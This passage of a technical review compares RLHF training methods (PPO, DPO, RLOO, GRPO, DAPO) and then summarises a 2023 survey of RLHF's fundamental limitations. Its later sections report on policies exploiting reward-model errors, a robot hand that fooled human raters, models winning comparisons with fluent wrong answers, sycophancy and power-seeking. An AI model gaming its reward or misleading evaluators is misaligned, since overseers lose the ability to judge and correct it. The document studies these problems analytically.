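Xu and colleagues also proved that some policies minimize DPO's loss but are not solutions to PPO's objective. Suppose there are three possible answers. The SFT model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third, and the first answer beats the second in the only comparison in the data. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, however the rest is divided. A policy that writes the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has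 judged the third answer. PPO's KL penalty would be infinite for the same policy.

The proof doesn't show that DPO training ends up with such policies in practice. In a small simulation, though, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. When DPO's starting model had been trained on unrelated text, only 55% of its answers on a safety dataset were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the dataset raised that to 72%. Xu and colleagues then had the policy write new answers, ranked them with a reward model and trained on those pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the policy's answers were as safe as PPO's but less helpful.

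In direct comparisons of the dialogue policies, human judges preferred PPO's answers in 45% of cases and DPO's in 29%, with the rest ties. GPT-4's judgments on 100 prompts split 42% to 30%, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference was much larger on code. DPO solved none of the CodeContests test problems and often wrote meaningless fragments, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%, with ten submissions allowed per problem. DPO's score of zero may mean that this run was as badly tuned as Cohere's PPO.

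### How much the algorithm matters

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect of the choice of algorithm with that of other parts of training. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and changed one ingredient at a time. The SFT model averaged 56.8 points across 11 benchmarks.

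| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Best of 14 preference datasets instead of the worst, with DPO | +9.5 |
| PPO instead of DPO, on the same data | +0.7 on average, +1.2 at most |
| Reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | +0.6 |
| Four times as much data for the 13-billion-parameter reward model | −0.6 |
| More mathematics and coding prompts during PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

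The effect of data is somewhat inflated because two datasets of Chatbot Arena votes sharply lowered the safety scores. Without them, the gap between the best and worst datasets is 4.8 points, still about seven times the average effect of the algorithm. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's ratings of each answer on several qualities.

PPO had a higher average score than DPO with all five datasets on which the team compared them, and the difference was statistically significant. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its reported 2.3-point lead on safety comes entirely from one of the Arena datasets, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. With the other four datasets, their safety scores barely differed.

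Averages also hide gains on particular tasks. The larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%. When the team also drew PPO's prompts from GSM8K's training questions, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Training the smaller reward model on more data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse. Fudan's and Singhal's teams had also seen this kind of mismatch.

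Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better than PPO in a final experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This is probably a mistake, because their table lists 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size.

### Where the studies conflict

In each of the three studies, at least one method that generates new answers during training beat ordinary DPO. Tajwar and colleagues' explanation is that when good answers are unlikely under the starting model, the policy has to shift a lot of probability towards them, and it does this better if it keeps sampling and scoring its own answers. Fixed data can be enough if the starting model already writes good answers often. This explanation fits PPO's large lead over DPO on competitive programming and its small lead on general benchmarks.

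The studies disagree about PPO itself. Ahmadian's and Xu's teams both trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's dialogues and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data, which makes it possible to narrow down the cause of the disagreement.

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32% | 57%, plus 21% ties |
| DPO | 62% | 55%, plus 21% ties |

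DPO did about equally well in both studies, but PPO did better in Xu's. The task and model size were the same, so they probably don't explain the gap. Xu's team used the newer Llama 2, but a better base model should have helped DPO too. The remaining explanation is how each team implemented and tuned PPO. If ties count as half a win, Xu's PPO scored 67.5%, close to the 64.1% of Cohere's best RLOO run on Llama.

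The summarisation results support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues' PPO policy, also built on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, won nearly 80% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while Cohere's won 67.6%. The judges were different, and Huang's team trained on a million answers, at least three times as many as Cohere used.

The successful versions of PPO also shared features with Cohere's simplified version. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1, which Ahmadian and colleagues had found best. Ivison and colleagues made a single update per batch, so every probability ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect. Their good results therefore support Cohere's view of clipping.

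Findings on batch size also seem to conflict, but they suggest that an update benefits from more answers, as long as the answers are recent. Xu and colleagues found that larger batches helped a great deal. Ivison and colleagues found that going from 64 prompts to 512 cut training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the score by 0.6 points. They still used only 64 answers for each update, so with the larger batch, later updates relied on older answers. When they sampled four answers per prompt and used more of them in each update, most of the loss disappeared.

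Model size mattered in Xu's experiments. On introductory APPS problems, PPO scored 0.6 points below the SFT model at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 above it at 13 billion and 5.8 above it at 34 billion. Cohere's study included no models above 7 billion parameters, so its results don't rule out a similar trend for RLOO.

Neither Xu's team nor Ivison's tested RLOO. By mid-2024, none of these three studies had compared it with a well-tuned PPO, and it was still unclear whether a good value network was worth training.

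### Value networks since 2024

Most developers of open models have stopped using value networks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods without a value network as the default for language models, partly because they need less memory.

The most thorough comparison since then is Scale AI's *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). "Critic" is another name for the value network. The paper compares PPO with GRPO, which also judges each answer against others to the same prompt, across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The researchers gave both methods the same objective and varied the number of answers per update.

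Their explanation is that larger batches make an update less noisy, as a value network does, but can't correct the bias that comes from the network's mistakes. If B is the number of answers, the expected match between the update and the ideal direction is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the best match the method can reach and ν measures its noise. A perfect match is 1. Suppose c is 0.80 and ν is 100 for PPO, while c is 0.95 and ν is 400 for GRPO. With 64 answers, PPO's match is 0.50 and GRPO's 0.35. With 4,096 answers, they are 0.79 and 0.91. The lines cross at about 630 answers.

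In the experiments on mathematics problems, GRPO overtook a PPO that relied heavily on its value network at about 1,000 answers per update. It matched but did not beat versions of PPO that relied on the network less. On longer tasks that the model carried out in a computer terminal, PPO was still ahead at 512 answers and GRPO caught up at 2,048, though there was only one training run per setting.

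These results may also explain why the value network added so little in Cohere's experiments, where answers were short and batches fairly large. But these results come from tasks whose outcomes can be checked, and Wei and colleagues gave their value network information that neither the policy nor an ordinary RLHF value network receives, including the reference answer in mathematics.

In theory, a value network's main advantage is that it can identify which parts of an answer helped. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, point out that methods without one usually give every token in an answer the same signal. However, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's value networks distinguish good answers from bad ones but don't track changes in value within an answer. Such a network has little advantage over the simple average that RLOO uses.

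Researchers disagree about how to fix PPO. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that standard fixes, such as training the value network before the policy, were not enough, and proposes a value network that generates written reasoning before it outputs a value. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes PPO's instability to the way developers update the policy, and reports that the instability decreases when each update is small and has little noise.

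DPO still has a practical advantage in small projects. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model specialised in statistics, three GRPO runs from the same SFT model scored between 54.0% and 57.2% on GSM8K, and DPO scored 57.9%. The team found GRPO highly sensitive to its settings. The scores were close, so DPO's main benefit was that it needed less tuning.

### What the labs tested first and what they use now

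OpenAI had published some tests of PPO's parts before 2024, including its value network and KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues had also said that much larger reward models did not necessarily help, as Ivison and colleagues acknowledge. But none of the four founding papers compared PPO with REINFORCE, so Cohere's published comparison was new.

The settings that Xu and colleagues identified had mostly been used before. OpenAI's 2019 code already whitened the advantages, and InstructGPT's batches already contained 512 answers. Xu and colleagues also credit the moving reference model to the InstructGPT paper. Their study mainly showed how much worse PPO could perform when others left these settings out.

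Apple provides the clearest evidence that a company adopted one of the simpler methods. Its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), says that Apple "continued to use" RLOO as its main RLHF algorithm for both its on-device model and its larger server model. The report cites Ahmadian and colleagues for the method but doesn't say whether their comparison persuaded Apple or whether the company ran its own.

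Other companies chose different algorithms. Mistral AI used DPO for Mixtral-Instruct, and DeepSeek developed GRPO. Xu and colleagues state that ChatGPT and Claude both used PPO, but they cite only the products themselves, from 2022 and 2023, so their statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic use now.

Cohere's "Back to Basics" probably didn't cause the wider move away from value networks. DeepSeek published GRPO in the same month, February 2024, so neither paper is likely to have prompted the other. Wei and colleagues date the change in open-source work to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and released in January 2025.

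## Dissecting DeepSeek's GRPO recipe

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly with automatically checked answers and little human feedback. A program compares the answer to a mathematics question with the known solution, or runs code against tests. R1 is still relevant to RLHF because DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, descends from PPO, and outsiders who rebuilt the training ran into familiar problems. Answers kept getting longer, and the published recipe did not reproduce the lab's scores.

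DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using it to train R1-Zero directly from a base model (one trained only to continue text), with no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, which DeepSeek interpreted as the model learning to think for longer. DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version interrupts its own solution to recheck the steps.

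### GRPO's formula

For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The advantage of answer i depends on how its reward r_i compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. The objective is then

J = E (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( w_i,t A_i , clip(w_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i and w_i,t is PPO's probability ratio for token t. GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty. Many outsiders leave it out for reasoning tasks, because an answer checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, as a reward model does.

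*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this formula biases training in two ways, by dividing by the answer's length and by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### Why long wrong answers get off lightly

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question. Two are correct and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. Each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The table shows the weight on each token, omitting the shared factor 1/G. The last column uses Liu and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by a constant, here 1,000.

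| Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

GRPO penalizes each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of the short one, and the long answer's extra tokens don't make up for this. An unbiased update weights an answer's total log probability in proportion to the advantage, regardless of length. GRPO weights the short answer's total by −0.01 and the long one's by −0.001, which gives the policy an incentive to make its wrong answers longer.

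For correct answers, the bias instead favours short ones, so whether answers get longer overall depends on the balance between the two effects. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same analysis and supports it with an experiment in which a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

### Hard and easy questions

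Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If 8 of 16 answers to a question are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO doubles the raw advantages. If 1 or 15 of the 16 are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and GRPO multiplies them by 4.1. Questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or right therefore gain weight relative to the others, and training no longer maximises plain average accuracy.

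PPO programs often whiten advantages too, but usually over a whole batch, which rescales every question by the same amount.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accepts both criticisms but overstates the second. It describes the advantages on very easy and very hard questions as larger than those on evenly split ones. In the example, the single correct answer gets 3.9, but the 15 wrong ones get only −0.26 each, so the average size is 0.48, compared with 1 for the evenly split question. The division in GRPO gives lopsided questions more weight than they would otherwise have, but still no more than evenly split ones.

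### The corrected version

Liu and colleagues call their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It removes both divisions:

J = E (1/G) Σ_i Σ_t min( w_i,t Ã_i , clip(w_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Ã_i ),  with Ã_i = r_i − mean(r)

In code, the fix divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. The new advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor, so the fix brings GRPO close to that simpler method.

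The team compared the two versions on competition mathematics questions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training showed the same difference in length.

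Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for open models of that size trained in this way. This is weaker support for the method because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, of which the model got 13 right, and the rival models differed in more than the loss. One rival, PRIME-Zero, averaged 55.9% on the other four benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for the Dr. GRPO model.

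The finding most relevant to RLHF is that all five open PPO programs Liu and colleagues examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divide by the length of the answer, which PPO's formula doesn't do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where every training text fills a window of the same length, so dividing by length only rescales the loss. In reinforcement learning the lengths vary, so the division introduces a bias. Earlier outside studies that used such libraries may have had this bias on top of any preference for length in their reward models.

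Conclusions drawn using the biased version of GRPO can still hold after the bias is corrected. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on correct answers with training only on wrong ones. Its experiments showed the same trends with Liu and colleagues' corrected variant as with ordinary GRPO.

### Did the bias lengthen R1-Zero's answers?

Liu and colleagues suggested that the length bias might partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Their own measurements give only limited support to this. They gave R1-Zero and its base model 500 mathematics questions and measured the length of the answers in characters.

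| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The bias probably didn't cause most of the growth. If it had, wrong answers should have grown faster than correct ones, but both grew about eightfold. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model got wrong, and a policy can't always predict which of its answers will fail.

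It is also uncertain whether DeepSeek's program divided by length. Liu and colleagues took the formula with that division from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematics. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and again in the R1 report, DeepSeek wrote the objective without it, using the probability of the whole answer instead of the probabilities of separate tokens. Taken literally, that version has no length bias, but it is probably shorthand, since DeepSeek describes clipping as affecting individual tokens. The evidence for the difficulty bias is stronger because all of these formulas include the standard deviation.

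Liu and colleagues found that the base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning, so the "aha moment" was less sudden than it seemed. They also sampled 100 answers per question from R1-Zero. For nearly half of the questions, answers with such self-checking were no more accurate than the others. Reflective words did become five to seven times as frequent during training, according to DeepSeek's own counts.

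The answers grew longer partly because DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length. It doubled the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200 of 10,400, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. Its chart of how often the word "wait" appears also spikes after about step 8,000.

### DAPO and the missing 17 points

DeepSeek had also applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B and reported 47% on AIME 2024. Outsiders could try to match that score because the base model was open. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University, got only 30% with plain GRPO. Other teams had struggled too, and Yu and colleagues suggested that the R1 report might have left out critical details.

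They then added five changes one after another and published the code and data.

| Change | What it does | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Clip-higher | Raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Deducts more and more reward near the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight | 42% |
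| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

The final version beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps.

**Overlong filtering** drops the fixed bad score that OpenAI's early work gave unfinished text. A summary that runs past 48 tokens is usually poor, but a long derivation may be sound and need more room, so punishing it can discourage sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues later added a softer penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between, earns 0.5 instead of 1.

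**Clip-higher** raises the upper limit in PPO's clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, training on one batch has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, and the policy's answers to a question soon become nearly identical. The higher limit kept the answers more varied.

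**Token-level loss** fixes the fault that Liu and colleagues described four days later. It divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts as much as one in a 100-token answer. The change added only one point of accuracy, though Yu and colleagues found that it made training more stable and the growth in answer length healthier. They kept the division by the standard deviation.

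Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain. If all 16 answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Such questions become more common as the policy improves. Dynamic sampling replaces them with new ones until every question in the batch has mixed results.

Yu and colleagues tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, so the measured gain from each depends on the order. Dynamic sampling might have added less if it had come first. The total gain is more convincing, because they averaged AIME scores over 32 attempts at each question.

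### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek has since published many of the missing details. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and an expanded version of DeepSeek's own report has a long supplement on training. The supplement covers the run that DAPO had tried to match.

| | DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run | DAPO |
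|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | No penalty |
| Clip range ε | Not given for this run | 0.2 down, 0.28 up |

The two set-ups are alike in several ways, so the clip range stands out. For R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, fifty times the usual value. This clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at −9 and 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and the upper limit applies only once a token has become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial and says a low value cuts off the gradients of many tokens and makes the model worse. It credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large clip range.

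Yu and colleagues therefore changed the right setting, but raised it only from 0.2 to 0.28. If DeepSeek also used a value near 10 for the Qwen run, that could explain part of the 17-point gap. Cohere's finding that clipping hardly mattered came from runs with two updates per batch rather than 16.

DeepSeek's supplement also supports the setting of λ = 1 for PPO that two outside teams, Ahmadian's and Xu's, had already chosen. On mathematics questions, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO with λ at 1, but considerably worse with λ at 0.95, the default in most open programs. DeepSeek prefers GRPO mainly because it needs less memory and tuning. It also points out that PPO's KL penalty, which accumulates token by token, may discourage long answers. DeepSeek thus agrees that the choice of algorithm affects length, but it presents the longer answers GRPO allows as an advantage. It concedes that R1 still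 overthinks simple questions.

The final model did go through a stage closer to ordinary RLHF. The report explains how DeepSeek corrected for length in the reward model, which labs rarely describe. DeepSeek had its V3 model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. The policy could still over-optimise the reward model. In one run, the reward score kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests, so DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

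In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek corrected a bias in GRPO's KL estimate, which the R1 report had described as unbiased. Sampling answers from a slightly older version of the policy skews the estimate, so DeepSeek weighted each term by the probability ratio to compensate. It also began to skip answers with negative advantages when the policy had moved too far from the version that generated them. Neither change addresses the length or difficulty bias.

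### Random rewards and the choice of base model

Outsiders could study these methods cheaply because Qwen's models were free and good at mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) showed that relying on these models was risky, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when it was trained with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

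A model shouldn't learn anything from random rewards, because on average they raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. As in the DAPO example, it limits increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones, so the policy shifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which happens to work well on these questions.

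Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

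The prompt may also matter. Liu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same benchmark before any training, and it scored 50.6% with Qwen's standard prompt template and 69.0% with none, a difference of 18.4 points. A large part of the gain from random rewards could therefore be the model recovering an ability that an unsuitable prompt had suppressed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also warns that studies of random rewards used different prompts, which can change the starting score substantially.

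Spurious rewards can help models other than Qwen. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), they helped a Llama model on two types of task. That model almost never wrote code before or after training, so a switch to code can't be the reason. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on versions of OLMo-2 saved during its pretraining. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied them. On this view, random rewards bring out abilities the model already has and the prompt points towards. *Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as unresolved.

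In other studies, a higher score for one base model doesn't show that the reward or the algorithm taught it anything. The starting point mattered a lot in Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama. Dr. GRPO raised the average score of a plain 3-billion-parameter Llama by 3.5 points. It raised the score by 20.6 points when the team had first trained the model on mathematical questions and answers.

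The length bias follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the choice of model, and Liu and colleagues saw its effect on both Qwen and Llama. The evidence for DAPO's improvements is weaker, because Yu and colleagues tested them on a single Qwen model and a contest held before that model came out. Exposure to the contest problems in training can't easily explain the gap between 30% and 50%, since every run started from the same model. But the changes might add much less to a model that starts out worse at mathematics.

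## The 2023 survey of RLHF's fundamental limitations

DeepSeek could use programs to check R1's mathematics and code, but no program can tell whether advice is wise or a summary is fair. Training an assistant therefore still depends on human judgement and on a reward model that imitates it. Most outside studies tried to make RLHF work better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) instead examined which of RLHF's problems could be solved at all. Its 32 authors, most of them at universities, surveyed more than 250 papers.

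### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems and sort them by the stage of RLHF in which they arise. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers facing a fundamental problem can only avoid RLHF or add other safeguards.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
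|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including unrepresentative labelers and careless mistakes | 4, including tasks too hard to judge and labelers who can be misled |
| Reward model | 1, the difficulty of evaluating it | 4, including diverse preferences and exploitable errors |
| Policy | 4, including jailbreaks and less varied answers | 2, failure in new situations and power-seeking |
| Reward model and policy together | 2, including errors that build up between rounds | 0 |

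Errors can build up when, for example, a reward model slightly overrates jargon. The policy writes more of it, and labelers then compare answers that nearly all contain jargon. Once the policy stops writing plain answers, the labelers can no longer show that they prefer them.

The survey describes the line between tractable and fundamental problems as "soft". It also says that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but its discussion section makes clear that a "not" is missing. An appendix calls five of the 23 classifications "marginal" and a sixth "trivial". A consistent rule would put careless mistakes by labelers and a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers in the same category, because both can be reduced but not eliminated. The survey counts the careless mistakes as tractable because better working conditions would reduce them, but it counts the reward model's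 errors as fundamental even though better sampling would reduce them.

Which problems the survey calls fundamental also depends on how it defines RLHF. Its definition requires a reward model, which excludes DPO. But DPO learns from the same comparisons by the same labelers, so a developer who switches to it keeps most of the problems with human feedback, including some classed as fundamental to RLHF.

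The evidence for the ten fundamental problems is uneven, and it is weakest for power-seeking. The survey cites theorems about optimal agents, but PPO doesn't produce optimal policies. Its examples from language models are sycophancy, which has simpler explanations, and a hypothetical chatbot that steers users away from difficult topics. Four of the other problems have stronger evidence.

### People cannot judge hard tasks well

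RLHF assumes that people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Casper and colleagues argue that this stops being true as tasks get harder, even when people have full information and plenty of time. They cite work at OpenAI in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also cite a study in which people missed security flaws that AI coding assistants had introduced.

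Labelers can miss half of the errors without ruining the training. Suppose they compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and 45% of them notice the error and choose the correct answer. If the other 55% choose at random, the correct answer wins 72.5% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer it. But if the wrong answer reads better and everyone who misses the error chooses it, the correct answer wins only 45%. The reward model then learns to prefer the wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons reinforces that preference.

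The argument is therefore strongest for errors that labelers share. These errors are also the hardest to correct for, because nobody has a good model of people's blind spots when they judge a system more capable than themselves. The problem may hardly arise on easier tasks. For instance, OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers about most Reddit summaries.

The OpenAI team found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Casper and colleagues accept that such help may be useful but point out that someone must first make sure the assistant is trustworthy. In three experiments they cite, AI feedback disagreed with human feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. They also say that solving the problem would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does". On that reading, a labeler with a capable assistant may already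 be doing something other than RLHF, so their claim is partly a matter of definition.

### People can be misled

A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. Where the two differ, reinforcement learning favours answers that people approve of by mistake, even if no one intends this. In the example above, a policy that happens to write its wrong answers more fluently will win more comparisons, and training will reinforce the fluency.

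The clearest case in the survey comes from robotics, where researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Casper and colleagues classify this case as tractable because a better view would have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the object. A labeler reading a chatbot's answer, however, can see all of it and may still lack the knowledge to notice what is wrong.

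The evidence about language models was thinner in 2023, and the survey relied partly on news reports and essays. It cites an article about Galactica, a Meta model that had not been through RLHF, to support the claim that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong. It discusses sycophancy under one tractable problem and two fundamental ones, and says it is unclear how much of it RLHF causes. Researchers have since tested the claim directly on human evaluators.

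### One reward function for a diverse society

Standard RLHF treats all labelers as one person whose answers contain some random noise. Labelers in the labs' papers agreed with each other or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. If part of that disagreement reflects different values, a single reward model treats the minority's values as noise and favors the majority's.

The majority can win by far more than its share. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The usual loss gives A a score log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. The policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty satisfies

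π(A) / π(B) = π_SFT(A) / π_SFT(B) × e^(0.41/β)

If the SFT model wrote both answers equally often and β is 0.05, the ideal trained policy writes A about 3,300 times as often as B. It would reproduce the 60–40 split only if β were 1, twenty times the value OpenAI used for summaries. Real training runs move towards this ideal policy but don't reach it.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one option is always worth 1, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and seems worthless in the other 60%. The second has the higher average value, 4, but loses most comparisons. The same arithmetic applies to a community in which 40 people strongly favor an option that the other 60 slightly dislike.

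Collecting more anonymous comparisons would not reveal which groups of labelers have different preferences. A 60–40 split looks the same whether 60% of people always prefer A or everyone prefers it 60% of the time. The survey cites a proof that, without further information, binary comparisons can't identify a mixture of reward functions. Developers could get some of that information by recording which labeler made each choice.

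The agreement rates are weaker evidence of clashing values than they look, because many of the disagreements were about which summary of a Reddit post was better, and some labelers were probably careless. Wang and colleagues at Fudan had the same difficulty interpreting the doubtful labels in Anthropic's data.

Training with several scores can work better than training with one, at least when goals compete. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and training balanced the two scores with an adjustable weight. After three rounds, the model had improved on both, and the method handled the conflict between the two goals better than a fixed balance did. Judging the goals separately removes one source of confusion from the labels, but it doesn't settle what to do when two people disagree about what is harmful.

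Training on preferences also doesn't reliably reduce prejudice. *Aligning to What?* tested Llama 3 8B for open and hidden bias against African Americans after training it with DPO, RLOO and a related method. In most cases the bias got worse or stayed about the same. Results from one small model can't establish a general rule, and they may depend on the preference data.

Any assistant that gives everyone the same answer to a contested question will disappoint somebody. Casper and colleagues call this problem "trivial" because it limits AI alignment in general and not just RLHF. They compare RLHF with democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but is more acceptable than less democratic alternatives. The fairness of the procedure is then what matters. The philosophy paper *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly separates whether the chosen values are justified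 from whether choosing them was politically legitimate.

### Reward models as imperfect proxies

Even perfect labels leave a reward model room for error, because many different scoring functions fit the same comparisons. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, isolate this point by assuming that human feedback reveals the true reward exactly. They then define two ratios:

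κ = prompts with human feedback / all possible prompts

ρ = answers with human feedback / all possible answers to those prompts

Labs collect thousands to millions of human judgements, which cover a tiny fraction of possible texts. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of the Llama models, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of just ten tokens. The reward model has to estimate scores for the texts nobody judged. Reinforcement learning then searches for answers with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because the estimates are wrong.

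Low coverage doesn't show how serious the reward model's errors are, because every language model learns from a tiny share of possible texts, and nearly all of the 10⁴⁵ are gibberish that no policy would write. The errors matter if training leads the policy to write texts whose reward scores are badly wrong. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured this happening, and the run-together words in Huang and colleagues' failed runs are a later example.

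Casper and colleagues cite one theoretical result showing that proxies no policy can exploit are very rare in complex environments, and another proving that exploitation should be expected under mild conditions. They also cite experiments in which more capable agents exploited their rewards more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the larger policy over-optimised about as much as the smaller one.

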